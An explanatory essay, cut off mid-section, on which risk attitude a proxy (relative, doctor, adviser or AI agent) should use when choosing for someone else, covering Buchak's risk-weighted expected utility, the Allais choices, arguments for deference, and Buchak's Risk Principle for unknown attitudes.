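# Choosing Risks for Others: Which Risk Attitude a Proxy or an AI Agent Should Use

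## What is a risk attitude, and why is choosing for someone else different?

A risk attitude is how far a person will trade average value for certainty, or the reverse, given the values and probabilities of the outcomes. A risk-neutral person ranks gambles by their average value alone. A risk-averse person accepts a lower average for more certainty, and a risk-seeking person accepts a lower average for a chance of more. Decision theory began with people who choose for themselves, but relatives, trustees, doctors and fund managers take risks for other people every day. Companies now build AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision, to do the same. A person, institution or AI system that chooses for someone else is a proxy, and the person it chooses for is the principal.

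Johanna Thoma (2022) gives a medical example in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*. A patient with a life-threatening condition must choose between two treatments. Neither affects her quality of life, and she values each of her remaining years equally. Treatment 1 will certainly shorten her life by 2 years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. The average loss under treatment 2 is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years, slightly less than 2, so a risk-neutral patient chooses it. Another patient may choose treatment 1 to avoid the risk of losing 18 years. She has misjudged neither the odds nor the worth of a year, so it is hard to say what mistake she has made. A growing number of decision theorists accept that both patients are rational.

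### Two ways to represent caution

The standard account of rational choice under risk is expected utility theory. It works with the probability of each outcome and with its utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the person choosing. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

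The x's are the possible outcomes, the p's are their probabilities and u is the person's utility function. On this account, a rational person prefers the option with the highest expected utility.

If utility measures just how much the patient values an outcome, the formula can't account for her caution. She values every year equally, so losing 18 years is nine times as bad as losing 2, and the formula favors treatment 2. The usual remedy is to change the utility function so that each additional year lost counts as worse than the one before. The formula then favors treatment 1 if losing 18 years counts as more than ten times as bad as losing 2. Economists call such a function concave, and in expected utility theory, being risk-averse can only mean having a concave utility function.

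A curved utility function can represent risk aversion, but it doesn't distinguish between two reasons for it. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* describes Alice and Bob, who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, so her preference comes from what money is worth to her. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but when he considers the gamble as a whole, he prefers a guaranteed $50 to the risk of ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory assigns both of them a curved utility function, which misdescribes Bob if utility is meant to record how much he values money.

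A result by the economist Matthew Rabin, which Buchak also discusses, makes the curve of the utility function a less plausible explanation of risk aversion. If someone who maximises expected utility would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars. Her utility function has to bend noticeably over a couple of hundred dollars for her to refuse the first bet. If it bends like that at every level of wealth, further dollars soon add almost no utility. Yet plenty of people would refuse the small bet, and almost all of them would accept the large one if the possible gain were big enough.

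Buchak's own proposal, risk-weighted expected utility theory, leaves utility as a measure of how much a person values outcomes and puts her caution in a separate risk function. It starts by describing a gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible improvements. Under treatment 2 the patient is sure to do no worse than losing 18 years, and she has a 90% chance of doing 18 years better than that. Expected utility theory weights the improvement by its probability, which gives −18 + 0.9 × 18 = −1.8, the same average as before. Buchak lets the person decide how much weight to give a benefit that she will receive only with probability p. The risk function r(p) records that weight. For outcomes listed from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ), the formula is:

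REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Suppose the patient's risk function is r(p) = p², and each year of life lost counts as −1. The 90% chance of improvement gets a weight of 0.9² = 0.81, so treatment 2 scores −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42. Treatment 1 involves no uncertainty and scores −2. She therefore chooses treatment 1, even though she values every year of life equally.

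The score also gives her certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person finds as good as a given gamble. She finds treatment 2 as bad as losing 3.42 years for certain, while a risk-neutral patient would find it as bad as losing 1.8. The difference of 1.62 years, which economists call a risk premium, is how much she would give up on average to avoid the uncertainty. Much milder caution would lead to the same choice. She would choose treatment 1 whenever r(0.9) is below 16/18, or about 0.89, so she only has to treat a 90% chance as a little over one percentage point lower.

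The same method works for more than two outcomes, but it takes more steps. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a dull, stable job, with a utility of 4, for a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of spectacular success (7). The table shows how much weight three people give to each step up in utility.

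| Benefit from the start-up | Probability of getting it | Risk-averse, r(p) = p² | Risk-neutral, r(p) = p | Risk-seeking, r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of at least 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 more | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 more | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 1 more | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| **Value of the start-up** | | **3.10** | **4.01** | **4.88** |

All three people agree on what each outcome is worth and how likely it is. The risk-averse person stays in the stable job, the risk-seeking person leaves without much hesitation, and the risk-neutral person leaves because that option comes out ahead by 0.01.

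Buchak puts few limits on the risk function. A benefit with no chance of occurring must get no weight, a certain benefit must get full weight, and a better chance of a benefit must never count for less than a worse chance. She counts anyone who stays within those limits as rational, in the sense that their choices cohere. Reasonableness is a narrower standard. Someone who gives up many good things because she never leaves the house by car, for fear of an accident, may be coherent, but Buchak thinks her unreasonable because she gives the worst case too much importance. Nobody has drawn a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes. The difference matters more for proxies than for people who choose for themselves, because several of the rules philosophers have proposed for proxies refer to what is reasonable.

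### The Allais choices

Unlike the curved utility function, the risk function requires giving up one of the axioms of expected utility theory. The reason is easiest to see in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The chooser will draw one ticket from a lottery of 100. She first chooses between L1 and L2, and then, separately, between L3 and L4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
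|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer L1 to L2. The chances of winning are nearly the same, 10% and 11%, and the prize in L1 is five times as large. Most people also prefer L4 to L3, because L4 makes them millionaires for certain and L3 might leave them with nothing.

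No assignment of utilities can produce both preferences. L1 and L2 share an 89% chance of nothing, which cancels out when they are compared, so preferring L1 requires 0.1u($5m) + 0.01u($0) to be greater than 0.11u($1m). L3 and L4 share an 89% chance of $1m, which also cancels out, so preferring L4 requires the opposite, that 0.11u($1m) is greater than 0.1u($5m) + 0.01u($0).

The axiom at stake is independence, which requires a person who prefers one lottery to another to keep that preference when the same third lottery makes up an equal share of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the formal version. In the table, the last column corresponds to the third lottery. It is the same for L1 and L2, and the same for L3 and L4, so by independence it should not affect either choice. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is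 identical to L4, so anyone who picks L1 over L2 should pick L3 over L4.

In Buchak's theory the last column matters, because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank. Ticket 1 is one of ninety losing tickets in L1 but the only one in L3, where a risk-averse person gives it extra weight. Suppose that nothing, one million and five million dollars have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that r(p) = p² again. L1 scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 and L2 scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, so the person prefers L1. L3 scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901 and L4 scores 1, so the person prefers L4. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose L1 and L3.

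Philosophers dispute whether this counts in favour of the theory. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* gives three options: rejecting expected utility theory, calling the popular choices irrational, or describing the outcomes more finely. On the third, drawing the losing ticket in L3 means getting nothing and regretting a lost million, which is worse than just getting nothing, so the contradiction disappears. Buchak takes the first option. Arif Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, observes that the popularity of the Allais choices may be irrelevant, since the dispute is over how people ought to choose. Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg have questioned whether risk-weighted utility accommodates these choices, and Buchak (2017) answers them in *Replies to Commentators*.

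Giving up independence also has a drawback, because a person's choices may then be inconsistent over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most widely discussed worry about theories that give up independence. Suppose the risk-averse chooser above holds L4 and then learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven. Someone offers to replace her sure million with five million on tickets 2–11 and nothing on ticket 1. Under her risk function, the new gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the million is worth 1, so she accepts. But holding L4 and planning to accept that offer is equivalent to choosing L3, which she turned down at the start.

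Some philosophers go further and hold that only risk neutrality about value is rational, or at least that it is the right attitude for moral choices. Michael Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, thinks the usual arguments for this position fail to rule out risk-averse rivals, and he offers a new one based on long series of decisions. Thoma's treatments can illustrate the idea. If 10,000 patients take treatment 1, they lose 20,000 years between them. If they all take treatment 2, and their results are independent, they lose about 18,000 years and almost certainly fewer than 20,000. Over a long enough series, the option with the better average is almost certain to do better in total, so all but the most risk-averse people would want it chosen every time. Zhao's conclusion applies to a single choice only to the extent that the series one would prefer should guide what one does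 on a given occasion, which is a substantial condition for a patient who will face the decision once.

### What a proxy still has to decide

Now suppose the patient is unconscious and her brother must choose. He knows that she values every year equally, and he accepts the doctors' figures. If risk neutrality were the only rational attitude, he would know enough to choose treatment 2, which has the better average. But if several attitudes are rational, he could reasonably choose either treatment based on the same information. He also has to decide which risk attitude to use, and he can't work that out from how she values the outcomes or from the medical evidence.

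An institution can adopt a risk attitude on other people's behalf without noticing. Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. Analysts often work out these values from questions that involve no risk, then recommend whichever treatment offers the most QALYs on average. As Thoma points out, this amounts to making risk-neutral choices for everyone, whatever their own risk attitudes. One traditional technique, the standard gamble, does ask people to choose between risky options. But it validly measures how much they value a state of health only if they are risk-neutral, so it relies on the same assumption when the values are measured.

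The same gap exists for software. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine Nate and Kate, two people choosing where to have dinner. Both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as one at a mediocre restaurant. Both think they have an even chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are sure of getting one at the mediocre one. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate goes to the mediocre one because she would rather be safe. An AI assistant that knew only their rankings and the odds could not book correctly for both. A third diner, Tate, also goes to the mediocre restaurant, but because he dislikes the food at the fashionable one.

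Kate and Tate behave alike, and an assistant could describe both by giving the fashionable restaurant a low utility. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to record risk attitudes separately, partly because a single number cannot capture what Kate has in common with Nate but not with Tate. If the fashionable restaurant had a guaranteed table one night, Kate would want to go there and Tate would not. An assistant that had recorded Kate's caution as a dislike of the food would wrongly choose somewhere else for her.

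Thoma distinguishes three views on which risk attitude a proxy should use. She sets them out for the simplest case, in which there is one principal, the proxy knows the principal's risk attitude, and the two agree about values and probabilities.

- On the **deferential** view, the proxy should use the principal's own risk attitude, or a best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out.
- On the **required** view, the proxy must use one particular attitude, whatever the principal's or the proxy's own happens to be. The fixed attitude might be risk neutrality, or it might be the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.
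- On the **permissive** view, the proxy may use any reasonable attitude, including the proxy's own.

Suppose the unconscious patient is risk-averse, with r(p) = p², and her brother is risk-neutral. Under the deferential view, he must choose treatment 1. Under a required view, he must choose treatment 2 if the required attitude is risk neutrality, and will almost certainly have to choose treatment 1 if it is the most cautious reasonable attitude. Under the permissive view, he may choose either.

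Some positions combine these views. Buchak's Risk Principle, for instance, is deferential when the proxy knows the principal's attitude and required when the proxy does not. If only one attitude is rational, the permissive view becomes a version of the required view, because the proxy has only one attitude to choose from. It would still be an open question whether a proxy should defer to a principal whose attitude is irrational.

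The answer may also depend on whether the proxy is making a choice that would ordinarily be the principal's. The brother at the bedside stands in for the principal in this way, and so does an investment manager who looks after a client's savings. Stand-ins often have instructions, and by taking on the role they seem to take on a duty to follow them. Other people make choices that affect the principal but were never hers to make. A regulator who limits how much of a pollutant a factory may release chooses a level of risk for everyone who lives nearby. She ought to serve their interests, but no resident would otherwise have set the limit alone. Thoma suggests that any duty to defer may well be stronger for stand-ins than for policy-makers.

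A proxy can act on one person's behalf and impose risk on others in the same decision. When a self-driving car chooses how fast to take a wet bend, it makes a decision its owner would otherwise make, but it also sets a level of risk for pedestrians who had no say in how the owner drives.

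## Should a proxy follow the principal's own risk attitude when it is known?

We now set aside pedestrians and other third parties and return to the brother at the bedside. He is risk-neutral and favors treatment 2, but he knows that his cautious sister would choose treatment 1, the certain loss of 2 years, if she were conscious.

She finds treatment 2 as bad as losing 3.42 years for certain, so by her own ranking he would leave her worse off by the equivalent of 1.42 years. Philosophers' intuitions about such cases conflict. Buchak finds it intuitive that a proxy must use the principal's attitude when it is known, but Luc Bovens thinks a proxy may reasonably be more cautious than the principal would be. As Thoma observes in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, appeals to intuition will do little to settle the question.

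### Interests and autonomy

One argument for deference relies on Buchak's view that a person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are in her interest. On this view, treatment 1 is in the cautious sister's interest, while treatment 2 would be in the interest of a risk-neutral patient with the same values. A proxy who wants to do what is best for the principal therefore can't ignore her risk attitude.

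The argument applies to daring people as well as cautious ones. Buchak (2016), in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial*, discusses early trials of possible cures for HIV. Some of these trials appear to carry more medical risk than benefit for participants, which raises the question of whether researchers should let people join. Buchak argues that a gamble can be rational and beneficial for the person who takes it even if another option has a higher expected utility. If so, a poor average result isn't enough to show that volunteers are acting against their own interests.

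The other argument concerns the principal's right to run her own life. Among the philosophers Thoma discusses, Julian Jonker bases deference on respect for autonomy, and Lisa Hecht thinks failing to defer would be objectionably paternalistic. On a common definition, which Clatterbuck and colleagues use, people act paternalistically when they interfere with someone's autonomy without her consent because they believe it will benefit her. The brother would fit that description if he chose treatment 2 for its better average. This objection would stand even if treatment 2 were better for his sister, so it doesn't depend on Buchak's claim about interests. Some versions make an exception for choices that clearly go against the person's own interests.

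### Doctors and their patients

In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) applies both arguments to medicine. He imagines a doctor who can't tell which of two invented diseases a patient has. Examplitis is mostly harmless, while caseopathy is severe and disabling. The only treatment cures caseopathy, does nothing for examplitis and has unpleasant side effects for everyone. Treating the patient leads to a middling result either way, while not treating leads to the best result if the disease is examplitis and the worst if it is caseopathy.

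Most people accept that the patient's own values should settle how bad the side effects are compared with the disease. Makins argues that her attitude to risk should count just as much. A doctor can respect a patient's autonomy by trying to make the choice she would have made, which depends partly on her risk attitude. Doctors also have a duty to promote their patients' well-being. Some philosophers think well-being consists in getting what one prefers, and others think preferences are only good evidence of it. Makins argues that both groups should defer to the patient's risk attitude, because people have preferences about the risks they run as well as about outcomes, and he sees no reason to treat the two differently.

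British law gives patients' willingness to take risks some weight. Since the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery* decision of 2015, doctors have had to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment, roughly those that would matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position or to that particular patient. According to *Ten years on*, a review of the law since then, some later cases allow doctors to consider whether a particular patient was prepared to run a risk. Examples are a patient with an unusually high tolerance for pain and a mother who places great value on giving birth vaginally. This supports Makins only partly, because the cases concern which risks a doctor has to disclose, and both examples describe how much someone minds an outcome, not how she weighs a chance of it.

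Makins considers two objections to his own argument. The first is that doctors don't have to copy everything about how their patients make decisions. Some people agonise and others go with their gut, but nobody expects a doctor to agonise on a patient's behalf. Doctors might have no more reason to defer to a patient's risk attitude. The second is that some patients dislike their own risk attitudes. One always plays it safe and wishes she could bring herself to take the risks that some benefits require. Another habitually gambles and thinks himself foolhardy. It seems wrong for a doctor to reproduce a trait that the patient regrets.

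He proposes that doctors should follow the risk attitude a patient endorses on reflection. He compares the reluctant gambler to a smoker who is trying to quit but badly wants a cigarette, since each has an immediate desire that is a poor guide to what is good for them. He thinks this also answers the objection about decision-making styles, because people can have desires about their risk attitudes even if the attitudes themselves aren't desires.

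The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several replies, which mostly disagree about this last step. Kelley (2023), in *Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy*, points out that it covers both patients who approve of their own risk attitude and patients who wish they had a different one. Kelley accepts that autonomy and well-being may support deference in the first case but finds this less clear in the second. Suppose an unconscious patient has always chosen the safest treatment but has often said she wished she were braver. A doctor who chooses a risky operation follows her wish but also does something she would have refused if awake, which is an odd way to respect her autonomy.

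A doctor may also find no endorsed attitude to follow, because many patients have never thought about whether they approve of their own caution. It is unclear, too, why reflection should stop at the second level, since someone could wish to be braver and also wish that she cared less about bravery. *Autonomy requires more curiosity and less deference to risk* (2023), a commentary on mental health care, warns that deferring to a risk attitude may replace real curiosity about what a patient wants. It favors an understanding of autonomy that gives more weight to relationships.

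In *Defending deference*, his response to critics, Makins (2023) groups their criticisms under two themes: whether his view defers too much or too little, and how doctors could find out patients' attitudes. The second problem looks manageable for patients who can talk. In the questionnaire study *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings*, patients, carers and staff could discuss risk in a structured way and make decisions based on the information. They were generally less willing to take risks with health than with money, so a doctor shouldn't infer a patient's attitude to the risks of surgery from how she invests. Such discussions don't reveal whether patients endorse the attitudes they express, and they don't help once a patient is unconscious.

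### Is a risk attitude a means or an end?

Makins tries to remain neutral about what kind of attitude a risk attitude is, but Thoma thinks the case for deference depends on it. In her 2013 book, Buchak treats a risk attitude as a way of getting the things one values. H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, by contrast, describe it as a desire about chances themselves. For example, someone may object to facing a 10% chance of losing 18 years whether or not she goes on to lose them. Paul Weirich similarly understands caution as disliking an option's riskiness for its own sake.

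Thoma offers a test to separate the two readings. Suppose the brother chooses treatment 2 and his sister is lucky, so she loses no years. If her caution was only a means, she has lost nothing she cares about, and she has two more years of life than her own choice would have given her. If she cares about chances in themselves, he has deprived her of something, because she wanted to avoid the gamble and he made her face it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a financial version, in which an adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on an extremely risky bet and wins. They add that the client may have a complaint even if he has lost nothing he values, because the adviser never asked for his consent.

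Another of their examples shows why the two readings are hard to tell apart. Pat dislikes waiting in airports and missing flights as much as Matt does, but she arrives three hours early and he arrives one hour early. One could say that they want the same things and have different strategies. But Pat also seems to mind the wait less because it makes her safer, which would make safety one of the things she values. Thoma thinks people's real attitudes may well contain some of each.

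If a person values chances for their own sake, the arguments from interests and from autonomy both support deferring to her risk attitude. Her feelings about risk are then among the preferences that make up her good, or at least among the best evidence of it, and respecting her autonomy includes respecting those preferences. If her risk attitude is only a means to her ends, the argument from interests fails. The brother wants his sister to have more years of life, as she does, and a reasonable gamble is a legitimate way to pursue that. The argument from autonomy then depends on whether one must respect how someone pursues her ends as well as the ends themselves.

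Thoma gives the example of a shopper who always takes the left of two heads of lettuce that look equally good. The habit is arbitrary, and she has no good reason to stick to it. A friend who shopped for her and took the one on the right wouldn't be disrespecting her. If risk attitudes are like this, the case for deferring to them out of respect is weak.

Most risk attitudes matter more to people than the shopper's preference for the left lettuce. The shopper would presumably pay nothing extra to get it, whereas the patient would give up as much as 1.62 years of life on average to avoid treatment 2. But other people don't automatically have to adopt a preference because it is strong. Thoma considers two ways in which a risk attitude could be only a means and still deserve respect. It could be a character trait that is important to a person's identity, or, as Dylan Murray and Buchak have argued,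 it could resemble a resolution about how much weight to give better and worse chances. Thoma doubts that the comparison with resolutions is enough. On Michael Bratman's prominent account, people have reason to keep their own resolutions because they want to govern themselves, and that aim doesn't seem to apply when somebody else is acting for them.

She also points out that a cautious person may not want a cautious proxy. A client who gives way too easily in negotiations might hire a lawyer because the lawyer doesn't. The client needn't disapprove of her own caution, so asking which attitude she endorses for herself, as Makins suggests, might mislead the lawyer. It would be better to ask how she wants the lawyer to act. If she has given instructions, the lawyer has a reason to follow them regardless of whether her risk attitude is a means or an end.

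Jacob Nebel and Buchak go further in an unpublished 2021 handout, which Thoma describes. They propose that if two reasonable risk attitudes would rank a pair of gambles differently, there is no fact about which gamble is better for the principal, whatever her own attitude. Thoma's two treatments are such a pair if risk neutrality and mild caution are both reasonable. The answer would be clear, however, if treatment 2 carried only a 0.1% chance of losing 3 years. To prefer the certain loss of 2 years, a patient would have to give a 99.9% chance of avoiding harm less than a third of the weight she gives certainty. Hardly anyone would call that reasonable, so on their proposal the gamble would be better for her even if she were cautious enough to refuse it.

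This proposal is hard to combine with Buchak's argument from a few years earlier that a person's own risk attitude helps determine her interests. If Nebel and Buchak are right, the brother can't appeal to his sister's interests in favor of either treatment, and choosing treatment 1 doesn't go against them. This gives him a reason to defer when he can't tell whether her caution is a means or an end, because treatment 1 is at least as legitimate as treatment 2 if it is a means, and treatment 2 takes something from her if it is an end. Only people who think that proxies must always use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, should reject this reasoning.

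### May a proxy be more cautious than the principal?

Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, defends the opposing view. He writes about a social planner who ranks policies using numbers that already reflect each person's own risk attitude. Suppose someone has an even chance of ending up with a utility of 16 or of 4. Because the numbers include her risk attitude, she finds this exactly as good as a certain 10. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue that a planner then has strong reason not to rank the certain 10 above the gamble. Bovens thinks the planner may add some caution of her own. One degree of extra caution in his model works by averaging the square roots of the two utilities and squaring the result:

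(0.5 × √16 + 0.5 × √4)² = 9

The planner therefore values the gamble at 9. She would choose a certain 9.5 over it for this person, who would rather have the gamble.

Bovens justifies this by how people feel when things go wrong. Someone who gambles and loses can take responsibility for her own choice, but good people find it harder to get over gambling and losing for someone else. A planner may therefore tell people that she understands why they would accept a risk but can't let the bad outcome happen "on my watch". Bovens considers the extra caution permissible, not obligatory.

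Thoma replies that if the proxy's distress is what matters, the natural approach is to count it among the possible outcomes. But then the proxy would be choosing partly for her own sake, and Bovens is discussing choices made for others. His argument must be that the proxy's feelings are a sign that the choice of risk attitude belongs to her. If so, it is unclear why she may depart from the principal's attitude only by being more cautious. A proxy for a very poor person could say that she can't bear to deny him his one chance of a decent life, and take a gamble he would have refused. Anyone who objects to that should be equally suspicious of extra caution.

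Many doctors seem to have the feelings Bovens describes. Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou (2018), in *Comparing GPs' risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients'*, interviewed a representative sample of 1,568 French general practitioners by telephone. On an 11-point scale, the doctors reported being considerably less willing to take risks with their patients' health than with their own. But the survey didn't compare their answers with what patients wanted, and some of the caution may come from a fear of complaints and lawsuits. Doctors' greater caution with patients also doesn't show that they have a right to override them.

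Professionals do have a more limited freedom to refuse. As Clatterbuck and colleagues note, a doctor doesn't have to order every possible test for a very anxious patient or perform a dangerous operation for a daring one. A financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but he doesn't have to help. Refusing leaves the decision with the client, who can find another adviser. Bovens's planner and the brother at the bedside, however, make the decision themselves. The brother's sister can't go elsewhere, so a freedom to refuse doesn't entitle him to choose as he likes.

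### When deference runs out

Someone who accepts deference in general may still not want a proxy to copy every risk attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that some drivers are more careful than others, up to a point, but argue that a self-driving car shouldn't imitate an owner who drives 30 miles per hour over the limit and cuts across lanes. The danger to other people is enough to rule that out, and they suggest that the car would probably also fail the owner, who likely has a deeper preference not to get hurt. The question is harder when the risk falls only on the principal. Makins notes that people generally have the right to make healthcare choices for themselves that others consider irrational, but he leaves open whether a doctor choosing for them should make the same irrational choice.

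Mistakes are another reason not to copy what someone would do. Suppose the sister is risk-neutral but wrongly believes that treatment 2 gives her a 30% chance of losing 18 years. She calculates an average loss of 5.4 years, so she says she wants treatment 1. Her brother could easily take this for caution. If he knows about the error, he can choose treatment 2 and still defer to her, because he keeps her risk attitude and corrects only the probability. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that it can be hard to tell whether someone gives extra weight to a risk or has misjudged it. Her brother needs some evidence of the mistake, such as a figure she has misremembered, and her disagreeing with him doesn't count as evidence.

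Even a principal with no false beliefs can give her proxy conflicting guidance. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a client who is cautious about both short-term investments and how much money she will have at retirement. If she makes the safe choice every time, she will very probably end up with much less than she could have had. In an invented example, a saver can either earn a certain 2% each year or buy a fund that has an even chance of gaining 25% or losing 10%, independently of other years. Suppose she values every dollar equally and her risk function is r(p) = p². If she considers each year separately, the fund is worth −10 + 0.25 × 35 = −1.25% to her, so she turns it down every year, and her $10,000 grows to about $18,100 after 30 years.

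Now suppose she treats the 30 years as a single gamble on her final savings. The fund has about a 90% chance of beating the safe option, and its median result is about $58,500. Under the same risk function, she would find it as good as a certain $46,000, so she should hold it throughout. An adviser who defers to her must therefore put her into the fund if he goes by her view of retirement, but keep her out if he goes by her view of each year. Knowing her risk function doesn't tell him which view to use. He could show her both results and ask which choice she stands by. If she might need the money next year, she has good reason to go by the one-year figure.

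## What should a proxy assume when the principal's risk attitude is unknown?

The adviser can ask his client which choice she stands by, but a doctor treating an unconscious stranger can't, and neither can the trustee of a two-year-old's fund. Pension schemes have the same problem with savers who never pick a fund, as does a company that must set up an AI assistant before its first user has said anything about risk. All of them need a default risk attitude to apply until they learn the principal's own.

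### Buchak's Risk Principle

Much of the debate is about Buchak's Risk Principle, which she states in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) for choices that affect one individual. Under this rule, a proxy must use the individual's risk attitude if she knows it, and otherwise must assume that he has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". Buchak adds that consent, hypothetical consent or sufficient evidence might replace knowledge in the rule, and she has no view about which is right.

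In an earlier paper, Buchak imagines an acquaintance who hurts his shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice will leave a spasm moderately painful and a pulled muscle mildly painful. She thinks he could reasonably choose either for himself, but a helper who doesn't know his attitude to risk should use ice. The helper would deserve criticism for using heat even if it worked and the acquaintance would have chosen it himself. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, though, the helper should use heat.

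The words "within reason" allow for that last case. Buchak imagines someone who values success as a musician ten times as much as success as a lawyer. If she had a 98% chance of succeeding in music, she would be unreasonable to choose law for safety's sake. Buchak also rules out maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcome alone, because it ignores all better outcomes. As a rough limit, which she calls very speculative, she suggests that a reasonable person might give the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half. In one study, people gave a similar weight to the worse-off half of a population in a hypothetical choice about medical outcomes.

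*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) translates the limit into Buchak's formula as r(0.5) = 1/6. Someone with that attitude who values every dollar equally would take a sure $17 over a coin flip between $100 and nothing. The function r(p) = p^2.5 comes close to the limit. With that function, a patient choosing between Thoma's two treatments accepts treatment 2 only if the chance of losing 18 years is below about 4.6%, while a risk-neutral patient accepts it up to about 11%. The original risk is 10%, so a doctor who follows the Risk Principle must give a stranger treatment 1.

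Buchak formally defines the default as the risk attitude that, for each probability p, gives the best p-share of outcomes the lowest weight that any reasonable person gives it. If one reasonable person is especially cautious about small risks and another about large ones, the default combines the caution of both, so it can be more cautious than any one reasonable person.

### Can anyone fault a cautious proxy?

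Buchak defends the default by arguing that nobody could fault a proxy for following it. If a gamble goes badly, the principal may complain that he would have given more weight to the bad outcome. A proxy who has followed the Risk Principle can always reply that she gave that outcome the weight he would have given it, if she knew his attitude, or as much weight as anyone reasonably could, if she didn't.

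In Buchak's main illustration, a carpool driver discovers that the seat belts in the back don't work. She needs every passenger's permission to drive them without working belts, but not to make them late by stopping to repair the belts. Buchak thinks this holds even if all the passengers turn out to have preferred riding without belts.

A passenger who would have preferred to leave on time can still complain that the driver was too cautious for him. Buchak acknowledges that it is odd to take only one of these complaints seriously and says she doesn't know why there is an asymmetry. She accepts it because it fits how people ordinarily decide for others and which complaints they think are reasonable.

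In her 2017 paper, Buchak also holds that a proxy owes the principal a justification whenever another choice would have turned out better, even if the principal is doing fairly well. The man with a spasm who got ice can ask why he didn't get heat. "Because it might have been a pulled muscle" is a good answer. If he had a pulled muscle and got heat, "because it might have been a spasm" sounds irresponsible. Buchak concludes that bad results need a stronger justification than good ones, which counts against a risk-neutral default. She also rejects maximin, because good results still need some justification. She sets the default at the risk attitude of the most cautious reasonable person, because nobody could reasonably demand more justification than that person would.

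These examples don't isolate risk attitude very well. Buchak gives no figures for the shoulder example. If going from mild to intense pain is worse than going from relief to moderate pain, ice has the better average outcome, and a risk-neutral helper would use it too. In the carpool example, the passengers could save a few minutes but could lose their lives, and in many countries the driver would be breaking the law. A better test would set a possible loss against an equally large possible gain.

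Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a financial planner who is more cautious than his client. If her savings shrink anyway, she can't complain that he took too much risk, because she would have taken more. But he has also lowered her chance of a high return, and they think she can complain about that, because income she never receives matters to her in the same way as income she loses. They add that anyone who gives the loss much more weight has already assumed a strong form of risk aversion, which is what Buchak's argument was supposed to support. Legal practice partly supports Buchak, since people are more likely to get compensation for actual losses than for missed opportunities. But scholars have also explained that practice by risk aversion, so it is weak independent evidence.

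The client has most to complain about when the planner applies the default to a choice she faces only once. Buchak holds that people should evaluate a series of choices as a whole. Even with r(p) = p^2.5, the saver choosing between a certain 2% and a volatile fund for 30 years would find the fund as good as a certain sum of more than $30,000, compared with $18,100 from the safe option. A planner who treats the 30 years as one gamble can therefore follow the Risk Principle and still buy the fund.

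Mogensen connects the Risk Principle to the ideal of justifying one's actions to each person they affect, which he associates with the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon. He doubts that someone who cares only about producing good outcomes has any reason to accept the principle. This helps explain the disagreement, because someone who adds up outcomes treats a missed gain and an equal loss alike. But the ideal doesn't clearly lead to Buchak's asymmetry either. A daring principal could reasonably reject an option as too cautious, just as a timid one could reject it as too risky. A proxy who doesn't know which of them she is choosing for may have no option that avoids both objections. Buchak avoids this problem only by counting objections to excessive risk and no others.

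### One person's possible futures

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma describes a later argument by Buchak from an unpublished 2021 manuscript. Buchak treats a risky choice for someone else as a problem of fairness among that person's possible future selves, as if they were separate people with competing claims.

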